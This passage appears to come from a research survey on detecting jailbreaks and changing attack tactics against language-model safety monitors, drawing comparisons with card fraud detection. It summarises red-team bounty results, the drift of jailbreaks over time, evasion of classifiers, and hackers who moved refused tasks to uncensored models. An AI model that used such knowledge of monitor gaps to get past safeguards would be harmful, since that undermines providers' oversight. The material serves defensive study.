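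Liang and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps its threshold fixed until errors in some recent stretch stray too far from the target, then discards the old data and begins estimating a new threshold. For $N$ sudden changes in $T$ rounds, its regret is of order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm using only past scores can do better. But the result assumes independent data, so it doesn't cover reactive attackers. With the theorem's constants, at least 815 attacks in a row would have to get through before the algorithm detected a change. A provider would have to use a more sensitive setting, which the theorem's guarantee wouldn't cover.

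### Alarms and betting

Change detection is the statistical study of when to raise an alarm about a stream of data. A detection method has to balance the detection delay, which is the time between a change and the alarm, against the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm if nothing ever changes. A more sensitive test has a shorter delay but also a shorter run length.

A test can have a long average run length and still often raise an alarm early. A test that raises an alarm immediately half the time, and otherwise waits for 2,000 requests, has an average run length of about 1,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by any fixed time.

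The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes many recent tests that use imaginary gamblers like those in the coin-betting method. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that something has changed, at odds set so that the gambler cannot expect to profit if nothing has changed. Large wealth is therefore evidence of a change. If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. This wealth is an example of an e-process.

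Nobody knows when a change will happen, so the test starts a new gambler in every round and adds up their wealth. This total is an e-detector, as defined in *E-detectors* (2022). If the alarm sounds when the total reaches $A$, the average run length is at least $A$. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) shows that, for its version, the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ rounds is also at most $m/A$. Another version gives later gamblers less starting money, so that all the gamblers together start with at most one unit. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but makes late changes slower to detect.

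A gambler could test a monitor that normally misses at most 5% of attacks with stakes that multiply the money by 10.5 after each miss and halve it after each catch. At a miss rate of 5%, the gambler breaks even on average. If a new tactic gets past the monitor every time, three misses turn one unit into 1,158. An alarm set at 1,000 therefore sounds after at most three attacks, while false alarms come on average no more than once in 1,000 labelled attacks. The chance of a false alarm during a stretch of 167 attacks is at most 17%.

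The alarm needs only three attacks, far fewer than the 12 to 29 that a trailing detector needs under Fixed Share. But it doesn't identify a better detector, and it still needs labels. Collecting three labeled attacks takes about seven hours with full labels, but about 30 days with random audits of 1%, which is almost twice as long as a stretch between changes.

These stakes are also too high to detect a partial failure, because the gambler's wealth tends to grow only if the miss rate exceeds about 23%. Lower stakes can detect a rise from 5% to 10%, but even the best ones would need about 330 labelled attacks. A provider can run gamblers with different stakes and average their wealth without losing the guarantee, but the delay is somewhat longer.

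### Watching scores instead of labels

A test for changes in a classifier's scores doesn't have to wait for labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on 800 streams, covering four safety classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts, most of them harmful.

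Leong's main test compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each possible cut-off, the test finds the share of each sample's scores that fall below it. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the test on 50 streams of harmless prompts.

The test detected the shift in 86.8% of the streams, counting a detection only if the test also raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so the failures were all false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream. With the smaller window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

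But the shifted streams were mostly harmful prompts, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The test had to detect a switch from harmless prompts to harmful ones, which is easy if the classifier gives harmful prompts high scores. In the running example, only one request in a thousand is an attack, both before and after a change of tactics, and only the kind of attack changes. About 90% of windows of 100 requests contain no attack.

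In Leong's results, detection weakens quickly as harmful prompts become rarer. When harmful prompts were mixed into harmless ones at a constant rate, the main test needed a share of at least 20% to detect the change four times out of five. In a simulation, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 12% after 88 prompts and a share of 4% after about 930. If the delay kept growing at about this rate, detecting a share of 0.1% would take roughly 1.5 million requests, more than the whole running example contains.

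Changes in harmless traffic can also raise the false alarm rate. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and conversations with several turns, the main test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on this mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%, so a provider would need to recalibrate as its customers' use of the model changed. CUSUM's false alarm rate on mixed traffic was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

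Scores are also least informative about the attacks that matter most, those that already fool the classifier. Leong collected 22 such attacks against one classifier. It gave most of them scores like those of harmless prompts, and the test failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

Leong's betting test was not clearly better than the main test. In a smaller comparison, it detected all 120 shifted streams and raised no false alarms on 40 streams without a shift. But its theoretical guarantee requires the true average score of normal traffic, which Leong had to estimate from a sample. With the same reference data, the main test was faster, taking 27.5 prompts on average compared with 35.7 for the betting test.

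After an alarm, Leong's system tries to restore coverage, which is how often the classifier's prediction sets contain the correct label. It uses a conformal correction that gives more weight to older labelled examples resembling the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the correction had almost no effect. The program that estimates the weights could tell old and new prompts apart perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight. Coverage had fallen by up to 73 percentage points and recovered by at most 10.

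Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers per prompt fixed much of this for two classifiers on one kind of shift, raising their coverage by 33 and 20.5 percentage points. The test was hard because all the older examples were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful. The theory assumes that the kinds of prompts change but the relation between prompts and labels stays the same.

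### Telling new tactics from known ones

A monitor doesn't need a new detector when attackers return to a known tactic. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a test that should raise an alarm only when a new attack method appears, not when attackers switch between known ones.

For each prompt, their test uses the internal representations of the model under attack and works as follows:

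1. For each known method, find the share of its past prompts that are at least as unusual for that method as the new prompt. A small share is evidence against that method.
2. Average this evidence over the last ten prompts, separately for each method.
3. Take the known method with the least evidence against it.
4. Raise an alarm if even that method's evidence stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

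The decision depends only on the last 12 prompts, so evidence from an earlier tactic soon disappears. Qian and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm at any time falls exponentially as the threshold rises above the normal level of evidence. The chance of detecting a new method approaches one exponentially as the window grows, if the average evidence against every known method exceeds the threshold.

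The known method that most resembles the new one therefore limits detection. Suppose there are ten known methods with 100 past prompts each. The average evidence against a known method can then be at most 4.6, and guaranteeing 90% detection with a window of ten would require it to exceed the threshold by about 2.5 for every known method. In the experiments, this margin had a correlation of 0.98 with the detection rate across 11 attack methods.

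Qian and colleagues held out one attack method at a time and switched to it halfway through streams of 1,000 prompts. Their test detected the new method in 45.8% of streams. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected it in 64.8%. Neither version raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that each used a single known method, and both rarely raised an alarm when attackers switched between known methods.

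They also replayed recorded attacks against two existing jailbreak detectors. Without a source test, the detectors stopped 39.7% and 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding either version of the test raised these rates by 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points. The calculation assumes that sending a prompt to stricter review always prevents a harmful answer.

The proofs assume that prompts between switches are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the provider fixes the calibration data in advance. A reactive attacker could violate the first assumption by making prompts dependent and shifting their distribution. A more basic obstacle for a provider is that the streams contain only attacks. After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt to stricter review, so in ordinary traffic one alarm would subject all customers' later requests to that review.

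To use the test on attacks alone, the provider must first separate them from harmless requests. If it relies on the monitor's flags, it leaves out the attacks that the monitor missed. Auditing a random 1% of requests would avoid this bias, but in the running example it would take about 120 days to find the 12 attacks needed for a decision.

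## How do monitors for language models fare against changing attacks?

In the running example, attackers abruptly switch tactics five times in 100 days. Two kinds of study provide evidence about how realistic this is. In the first, researchers collect attacks over months and replay them against a monitor, so the attackers never react to it. In the second, people or programs attack a working system and adjust to its decisions.

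### Ten months of collected jailbreaks

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The researchers also retrained the detector every week on its own labels. Each week's version labelled the new requests, and they added those requests to the training data as if every label were correct. With false alarms held at 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the retrained one missed 0.3%, and retraining on true labels did no better.

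Self-training works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for last week's detector to flag them. Piet and colleagues found that it failed when they started with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the self-trained detector then missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% that a never-retrained detector missed. Retraining every two months instead of every week raised the self-trained detector's miss rate to 3.7%. With true labels, the miss rate stayed at 0.2% to 0.3% in all these cases.

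The drift was mild by the standards of the running example. If one of the 16 detectors misses 4.2% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, as the fixed detector did, its total loss is about 52. Hedge's small-loss bound then limits the monitor's loss to about 72, even if the monitor doesn't track changes.

But the dataset may make the drift look smoother than it was. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation based on 76 prompts from a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. The researchers drew ten a day, half the time favouring prompts with the most votes and half the time those gaining votes fastest. They interpolated the vote counts between archived copies of the site, which smooths out sudden changes.

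Attacks also make up about a sixth of the dataset, which helps self-labelling because at that rate fewer than 1% of the requests the detector labels as attacks are harmless. If only one request in a thousand were an attack, as in the running example, about half of the attack labels the same detector passes on to the next version would be wrong.

A sudden change would cause a different problem. An attack that gets past the detector enters the next week's training data as a harmless request, so retraining teaches the detector to keep missing it. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second method, active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does to a model:

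1. If a moderation classifier rates the model's reply as harmful, select the prompt for testing.
2. Use a language model to separate the harmful question from the text around it.
3. Combine that text with ten other harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, and send the results to a small test model.
4. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, label the original prompt a jailbreak.

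At a false alarm rate of 1%, active monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies. Its advantage over the self-trained detector was clearest on two kinds of automated attack that were not in the dataset. It caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that produced harmful replies, compared with 10% and 14% for the detector. But it can only act after the model has replied, and it is designed for jailbreaks that work with many different questions, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for reviewers and for training than to blocking them.

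Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design jailbreaks to evade it. They also limit the dataset to single messages written by people. Their results therefore describe oblivious attackers, and probably the ones who are easier to detect.

### Records of real misuse

Votes on a 2023 website may not reflect how attackers behave in 2026. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on more direct evidence from prompt logs that AI coding tools left on hackers' machines. The Talos researchers found no sophisticated methods of getting past safeguards. Simple approaches usually worked, and this was true of every model and platform they looked at.

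An attacker whose first approach works has no reason to try another, so a record with few changes of tactics may reflect weak defences. Attackers could change tactics much more often once a provider installs a better monitor.

Counting misses would also give a misleading picture of some of the outcomes in the logs. When a model refused one attacker's task, the attacker moved it to an uncensored model, which completed it. The first provider's records would show a successful block. In another case, the model wrote the basic attack tool before it began refusing, and then kept refusing. A monitor with that record would have a low miss rate for the conversation, even though the attacker already had the tool.

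Attackers exposed the logs by mistake, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented in them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) also reports that some hackers appeared to be using companies' compromised accounts. Banning such an account would cut off a legitimate customer, while the attacker could move to another stolen account.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) finds that real jailbreak attempts are not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations and have not become more complex over time, while toxic replies have become less common. The researchers see this as evidence against an escalating arms race. However, attackers could still be changing tactics often, because a new tactic can be as simple as the one it replaces.

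Providers' reports mostly describe what attackers use AI for. For example, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts a year of Anthropic's misuse investigations using MITRE ATT&CK, a database of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques. A "tactic" there is a stage or goal of a cyberattack, so two attackers could share a tactic and still get past a monitor in different ways.

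Google describes underground services that claim to run their own models but rely on jailbroken commercial ones. If a provider blocks the jailbreak behind such a service, the operator has to move all its customers to another at once, which would look like the abrupt switches in the running example. The security company Bitsight found that between July 2025 and July 2026, users were moving from fixed prompts to repeatable workflows that they test on several models. Both developments would make attacks change faster than they did in the 2023 data.

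The 76 website prompts give a rough idea of how often tactics change. They appeared over ten months, or about one every four days. Most were not new tactics for a monitor, because a detector trained on the first month still caught about 95% of jailbreaks nine months later. If each counted as a new tactic, there would be about 25 changes in 100 days instead of five, and the Fixed Share bound that counts only disagreements between detectors would rise from 203 to about 426.

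### Red teams against Anthropic's classifiers

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences they faced. Anthropic's classifiers have held up better, although the first version to do so refused far too many harmless requests.

That version was a prototype with one classifier for requests and another for replies. Sharma and colleagues trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They then invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

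Sharma and colleagues gave the attackers favourable conditions, offering up to $15,000 per jailbreak and describing the system's design to participants. For most of the programme, they also told participants which of their answers were detailed enough and let them try again. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the researchers later replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts, 14% succeeded against the model without classifiers and 0.5% succeeded against the model with them. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would be about 440,000 requests in the running example.

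Sharma and colleagues tested the improved version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, on a fixed set of generated jailbreaks rather than in this programme. The set included some kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the system's training. The evidence of resistance to adaptive attackers and the evidence of few false alarms therefore came from different systems.

Cunningham and colleagues later measured both on the same systems. They asked red teams for jailbreaks that would get a system to answer eight questions, and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if the system answered more than five with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

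| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier followed by a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| A linear probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

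The last system is the two-stage monitor that Anthropic ran on real traffic in December 2025. It has the lowest rate of jailbreaks per query, but this rate is based on a single jailbreak. If the system were no better than the oldest one, red teams would have about a 12% chance of finding at most one jailbreak in 198,000 queries. These counts are also not enough to tell whether the last system is more robust than the third. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the bounties between some of the tests.

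The zeros in the table apply only to the bounty programme. Experts working outside it found jailbreaks that got the third system to answer all the questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Time is a better measure of an attacker's effort than the number of queries, because a failed query takes little effort. The four jailbreaks that fully defeated the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each, and the one that fully defeated the second system took 100 hours. Red teams spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system, and the person who found its one high-risk jailbreak needed 30 hours. Most people who spent 30 hours on that system would presumably have found nothing.

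After further testing revealed two types of attack that its separate classifiers for requests and replies often missed, Anthropic trained a new classifier to read both together. An algorithm that only adjusted the weights given to the two old classifiers could not have created the new one.

### Building a detector from one example

How quickly a provider can build a new detector depends partly on how many examples of an attack it needs. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one is enough in *Rapid Response*. For each of six attack strategies, they showed a language model one successful jailbreak and had it generate 1,000 similar ones. They then retrained a classifier that screens requests on these jailbreaks and harmless queries.

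With one example of each strategy, the classifier reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average across three models. For unseen variants, the reduction was 93.6%. Text patterns that a language model generated in the style of hand-written ones worked well on close copies but considerably worse on variants.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries, since the researchers set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate. They acknowledge that the result is also partly due to training the classifier on harmless queries from WildChat, the same collection of conversations they used to measure refusals.

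Peng and colleagues prepared the attack variants themselves, to imitate what attackers might do next, and ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests per test set. The attackers in this test did not react to the retrained classifier, so a person who kept working against it might do better.

Learning from one example is still a large improvement on the 12 to 29 attacks that a trailing detector needs to catch up under Fixed Share. It also makes the first label much more important. If auditors check a random 1% of requests in the running example, an average of about 81 of the 167 attacks in each stretch get through before they see one or the stretch ends. A classifier as good as Peng and colleagues' would then miss at most about six of the remaining 86. Nearly all the missed attacks therefore happen during the wait for the first example, which the study leaves out by assuming that the provider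 can recognise successful attacks afterwards.

### Defences that learn during an attack

More recent systems try to learn during an attack. In Le and colleagues' proposed defence, a judge reads each finished conversation and decides whether the model did something harmful. If so, a language model writes a general rule about what to check for and how to respond. For each new request, the system retrieves the most relevant rules and adds them to the model's instructions. The model's weights never change, and the judge is the same model with different instructions.

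Le and colleagues tested this against two automated attackers that revise their prompts after seeing the defended model's replies. The attackers had a fixed number of queries for each harmful request, and the system began each test with no rules. The table compares attack success rates against the system with those against the best of four existing defences in each case.

| Model and attacker | No defence | Best existing defence | Learned rules |
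|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, attacker A | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, attacker B | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2, attacker A | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2, attacker B | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, attacker A | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, attacker B | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The learned rules help most when the model is easy to attack. On models that already resist most attacks, their advantage over the best existing defence is sometimes less than two percentage points.

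In a run of 100 harmful requests against DeepSeek V4 Flash, attacker A succeeded on 98 without a defence, usually within three attempts. With the learned rules, it succeeded on ten, typically in 11 or 12 attempts. Most of these ten successes came early, before the system had collected many rules.

Le and colleagues also tested how much continued learning adds to the rules already learned. They let the system learn from 100 harmful requests, then stopped one copy from learning further while attacker B continued. Over the whole run, attacker B succeeded 23.4% of the time against the undefended model, 13.4% against the frozen copy and 9.4% against the copy that kept learning, so most of the benefit came from the early rules. Because the attacker reacted to each copy separately, this comparison is closer to policy regret than to standard regret.

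The rules also cause false alarms. The refusal rate on harmless prompts from a jailbreak benchmark rose from 2.4% to 4.0%. This increase is about four times the 0.38 points that the improved version of Anthropic's prototype added on ordinary traffic, though ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer refusals than these prompts. In a separate test on harmless multi-step tasks, the refusal rate rose from zero to 5.1%. Performance fell further when the system kept learning during those tasks, because the judge misclassified some legitimate steps as harmful and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

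Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, describe a similar system with at most four rules for each type of attack. It also starts without any rules. They count every attack that succeeds while it is learning, which is the right way to measure an online defence because those early attacks do real harm. They report much lower attack success and no increase in refusals as the number of rules grows.

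However, the system can't learn from the attacks that look most innocent. Before the model replies, a classifier labels each request as harmless or as a type of attack, and the system never writes a rule for a request labelled harmless, even if the judge later rates the reply as harmful. For much the same reason, a monitor with one-sided feedback can't learn from the requests it allows.

Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) go further in this direction in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*. They put a small model in front of the main one to rewrite each request. The rewriting is meant to help the main model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. During use, the small model learns from feedback after every five requests. The system treats a request as harmful if the main model refused it, and it detects refusals using a list of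 208 phrases.

Learning during use is well suited to countering an attacker who keeps making small changes to a refused prompt, because each refusal makes the next variation more likely to fail. In one test, an automated attack succeeded 67% of the time without a defence, 40% with the rewriting model alone, and 23% when that model also learned during use. Learning during use accounted for 17 of the 44 percentage points by which the success rate fell.

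But because the system treats refusals as labels, it learns nothing from a successful attack, and wrongly refusing a question makes it more likely to refuse similar ones. Kaneko and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing in training examples with known labels and by limiting repeated changes in the same direction. To measure the effect on harmless use, they compared the model's answers, which improved, with reference answers. This comparison doesn't give a false alarm rate for real traffic.

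None of these defences has a regret guarantee. The theorems in the earlier sections concern weights on a list of detectors, whereas these systems change the detectors themselves. A provider could combine the two by keeping each weekly version of a retrained detector on the list. After nine months there would be about 40 versions, which would raise the regret bounds only slightly. If a bad week of self-labelling damaged the newest version, the monitor could return to an older one. But it would need true labels to detect the damage, because the damaged version's own labels would contain the same mistakes as its predictions.

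### Do the theory's assumptions hold?

The guarantees are most useful when tactics change rarely, the list contains a good detector for each tactic, and labels arrive soon enough to identify that detector.

The red-team results suggest that attackers could change tactics five times in 100 days against a provider with a strong monitor, but that doing so would take a lot of work. Suppose each change requires a new high-risk jailbreak, and each jailbreak takes 1,736 hours to find, as in the test of Anthropic's newest system. Finding five would then take about 8,700 hours, or 15 people working full time for the whole period. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from one jailbreak. Attackers with better automated tools could be much faster, and many people can use a jailbreak once someone has found and shared it.

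Finding a good detector for every tactic is harder. Peng and colleagues' classifier stopped most variants of attacks it had already seen, but Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector caught only 10% to 14% of unfamiliar automated attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found a similar drop when simulating intrusion detection in a large company's network. The complete system detected 57% to 61% of attacks in the main tests but only 17% of attacks of types Canale had not used for tuning. If every detector on the list fails like this, regret can stay low while most attacks succeed.

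A list with different kinds of detector offers some protection. Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe and a separate classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Active monitoring goes further by using different evidence, the model's replies, and it caught four to six times as many of the unfamiliar attacks as the self-trained detector.

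The learning defences avoid the problem of late labels by having a model judge every conversation as soon as it ends. This is expensive, and the judge may be wrong. In Canale's simulation, a language model that reviewed alerts removed 90% of the false alarms but dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks it saw. Even a careful human reviewer may not know the right label. As Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios, models also have to support people who look for security flaws for a living, and their requests can look the same as an attacker's.

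Active monitoring could help here too, by choosing which conversations people review. In the running example, with a false alarm rate of 1%, it would send reviewers about 100 harmless requests a day, roughly the workload of random audits of 1%. If it found unfamiliar attacks as often as in Piet and colleagues' test, and all ten daily attacks produced harmful replies, reviewers would also see five to eight of those attacks each day. They would then have the 12 labelled attacks that Fixed Share needs after about two days, compared with 120 days for random audits. But Piet and colleagues tested active monitoring only on attackers who were not trying to avoid it.

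## What does the record of fraud detection show?

For decades, banks and card companies have run monitors against attackers who change tactics. They find out about most of the attacks they miss, because customers notice missing money. Their experience is useful evidence about where attackers go when a defence works and whether reweighting detectors does better than retraining them.

### How a card fraud monitor works

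Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner uses. A payment goes through four stages:

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active.
2. Hand-written rules reject payments that are clearly fraudulent. These rules have to be fast and raise very few false alarms.
3. After the payment has gone through, further rules and a classifier compare it with the customer's past spending and give it a fraud score.
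4. Investigators take the payments with the highest scores, phone the cardholders, and block any card that a criminal has used.

The classifier therefore often acts too late to stop the first fraudulent payment, but it can stop the next one on the same card.

Investigators can check only a tiny share of payments, and their findings are the only labels that arrive quickly. For the rest, the company waits for customers to dispute payments they didn't make. If nobody has complained after a set period, such as a month, it treats the payment as genuine. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that in a real system, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but a large majority within a week to ten days.

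That is fast compared with other kinds of fraud. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the delay for insurance claims at months to years. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that issuers' deadlines cap the delay for card disputes. Delay also affects how well detectors appear to work. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cites tests by Parreira and Prati on eleven datasets, in which measured performance fell as labels took longer to arrive.

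### Recent labels and old ones

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders to test how best to learn from these two kinds of label. One set of payments covered 136 days from September 2013, and another covered 296 days from August 2014. About two payments in a thousand were fraudulent, twice the share of attacks in the running example. The researchers assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day, which in the larger set is one card for every 1,850 payments. This is close to the rate at which Anthropic's two-stage monitor flagged requests.

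Retraining one classifier every day on all the labels lets the older labels swamp the few that investigators supply. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained two classifiers each day and averaged their scores. One used only investigators' findings from the past 15 days, and the other used eight days of payments whose labels had arrived after a week's delay. The table gives the average number of fraudulent cards among each 100 that investigators checked.

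| Labels used for training | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, in separate classifiers | 35 | 37 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 32 |
| Every payment from the past week, as if all labels were immediate | 25 | 30 |
| Both kinds, pooled | 22 | 25 |
| Delayed labels only | 21 | 25 |

The classifier trained on every label from the past week was worse at choosing 100 cards to check than one trained only on the investigators' labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that investigators' labels all concern suspicious payments, so a classifier trained on them learns to separate frauds from genuine payments that look like frauds, which is what choosing the 100 cards requires. The classifier trained on investigators' labels was the worst at ranking payments in general. In the 2014–15 data, it gave a random fraud a higher score than a random genuine payment 87% of the time, compared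 with 96% for the classifier with every label. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the investigators' labels covered 15 days and the full labels only seven.

Retraining helped little without recent labels. In a second test, with a 15-day delay, a classifier trained once and never updated found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 in the 2014–15 data. Daily retraining on the delayed labels raised this to 24, and adding the classifier trained on investigators' labels raised it to 38. In the earlier data, the figures were 20, 24 and 38.

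Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried reweighting the two classifiers each day according to how well each had just done, which is a simple relative of Hedge. None of the versions seemed to beat a fixed 50/50 average. Even picking the best of nine weightings for each day in hindsight brought only a minimal improvement. A comparator that could change every day was therefore hardly better than a fixed one, so an algorithm for tracking changes could add almost nothing. Daily retraining had perhaps already dealt with most of the drift.

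The drift was also fairly mild, whereas in the running example a change of tactics can make a good detector useless overnight. To imitate a sudden change, the researchers joined payments from months that were not consecutive. The number of fraudulent cards found then fell by 7.7% with the two averaged classifiers and by 12.5% with delayed labels alone.

Investigators' labels are biased because they cover only payments that already looked suspicious. A standard correction gives more weight to examples that had a small chance of selection. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the classifier trained on investigators' labels, the number of fraudulent cards found per 100 fell from 32 to about 25. They attribute the drop to the correction reducing the influence of the riskiest payments, though they also used a different kind of classifier for this test. A provider still needs to correct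 for selection when estimating how many attacks it misses, but the correction may be a poor way to train a classifier that chooses what to review.

### Where fraud goes when a defence works

The best public figures on how fraud shifts from one method to another come from the British banking industry. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* covers losses on UK-issued cards from 2016 to 2025. In the table, a remote purchase is one a criminal makes online, by phone or by post with stolen card details. Each case is one defrauded card.

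| | 2016 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card losses | £36.9m | £4.7m | £4.7m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchase losses | £432.3m | £412.5m | £360.5m | £423.5m |
| Remote purchase cases | 1.44m | 2.43m | 2.13m | 3.20m |
| All card fraud losses | £618.1m | £524.5m | £551.3m | £594.9m |
| Card fraud losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 6.3p | 5.8p | 5.7p |

Criminals make counterfeit cards by copying the magnetic stripe of a real one. UK Finance says this fraud has been falling since 2008 because Britain and then other countries adopted chip cards. Criminals now typically use the counterfeits in countries that have not yet adopted chips, so some of the fraud probably moved abroad before it declined.

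The usual account is that chips pushed criminals towards buying things online with stolen details. The figures since 2016 are too late to show most of that shift, because remote purchases already made up 70% of card losses that year and counterfeit cards only 6%. From 2016 to 2025, counterfeit losses fell by £32 million and remote purchase losses by £9 million. The growth of online shopping is another obvious cause of remote purchase fraud. Judging by the ratio of losses to spending, total card spending grew by about 40% over the period, before adjusting for inflation.

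Banks' next major defence was stronger authentication, in which customers confirm an online payment with a one-time passcode or in their banking app. The consumer organisation Which? says these checks "briefly deterred" card fraudsters. Remote purchase cases fell by 12% from 2021 to 2023, then rose by 50% to a record in 2025. According to UK Finance, criminals now trick customers into revealing the passcodes, then use them to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet.

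Some of the fraud seems to have shifted to other methods during the quiet years from 2021 to 2023. Remote purchase losses fell by £52 million, while losses from criminals opening or taking over card accounts in other people's names rose by £53 million and losses from lost and stolen cards rose by £27 million. The similar size of the first two changes doesn't prove that the same criminals switched methods. Remote purchases may have been unusually high in 2021 because of the pandemic, and more cards were probably lost or stolen once people went out again.

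Outside card fraud, criminals increasingly persuade victims to send the money themselves. Banks can interrupt some of these scams by checking whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay. This helps when a criminal pretends to be the customer's solicitor or bank, but much less with a fake investment or online romance, because the victim does mean to pay the criminal. Impersonation scams fell from over half of losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses from investment and romance scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. However, victims of these scams can take years to realise what has happened, so many of the 2025 cases began earlier.

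These figures reflect both displacement and a real reduction. Card fraud fell by almost a third relative to spending from 2016 to 2025, and the share of attempted card fraud that banks stopped rose from 61% to 69% by value. But total payment fraud, including scams, rose from £1,205 million in 2020 to £1,280 million in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Fraud that customers didn't authorise fell by £80 million, while scams rose by £156 million. Even if all £80 million had moved into scams, it would explain only about half of their growth.

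Criminals also adapted by stealing smaller amounts from more people. The number of defrauded cards doubled from 1.82 million in 2016 to 3.78 million in 2025, while the average loss fell from about £340 to £158. A monitor would therefore have scored better in 2025 than in 2016 if judged by the total money lost, but worse if judged by the number of victims.

Most of these shifts took years, compared with 17 days in the running example. But these are shifts between whole channels, and annual totals don't show any faster changes of tactics within a channel.

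### How fraudsters react to a particular detector

Industry totals can't show how fraudsters respond to one company's detector. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026), which describes part of Amazon's fraud system, reports that fraudsters test the system for gaps, so fraud tends to collect just below the score at which Amazon investigates an order. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* adds that fraudsters sometimes retry old attacks to check whether the system still catches them.

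Careful measurements are scarce. In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) notes that traditional fraud detection does not account for the possibility that fraudsters adapt to it. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found that research on attacks against systems that process live data was recent and mostly theoretical.

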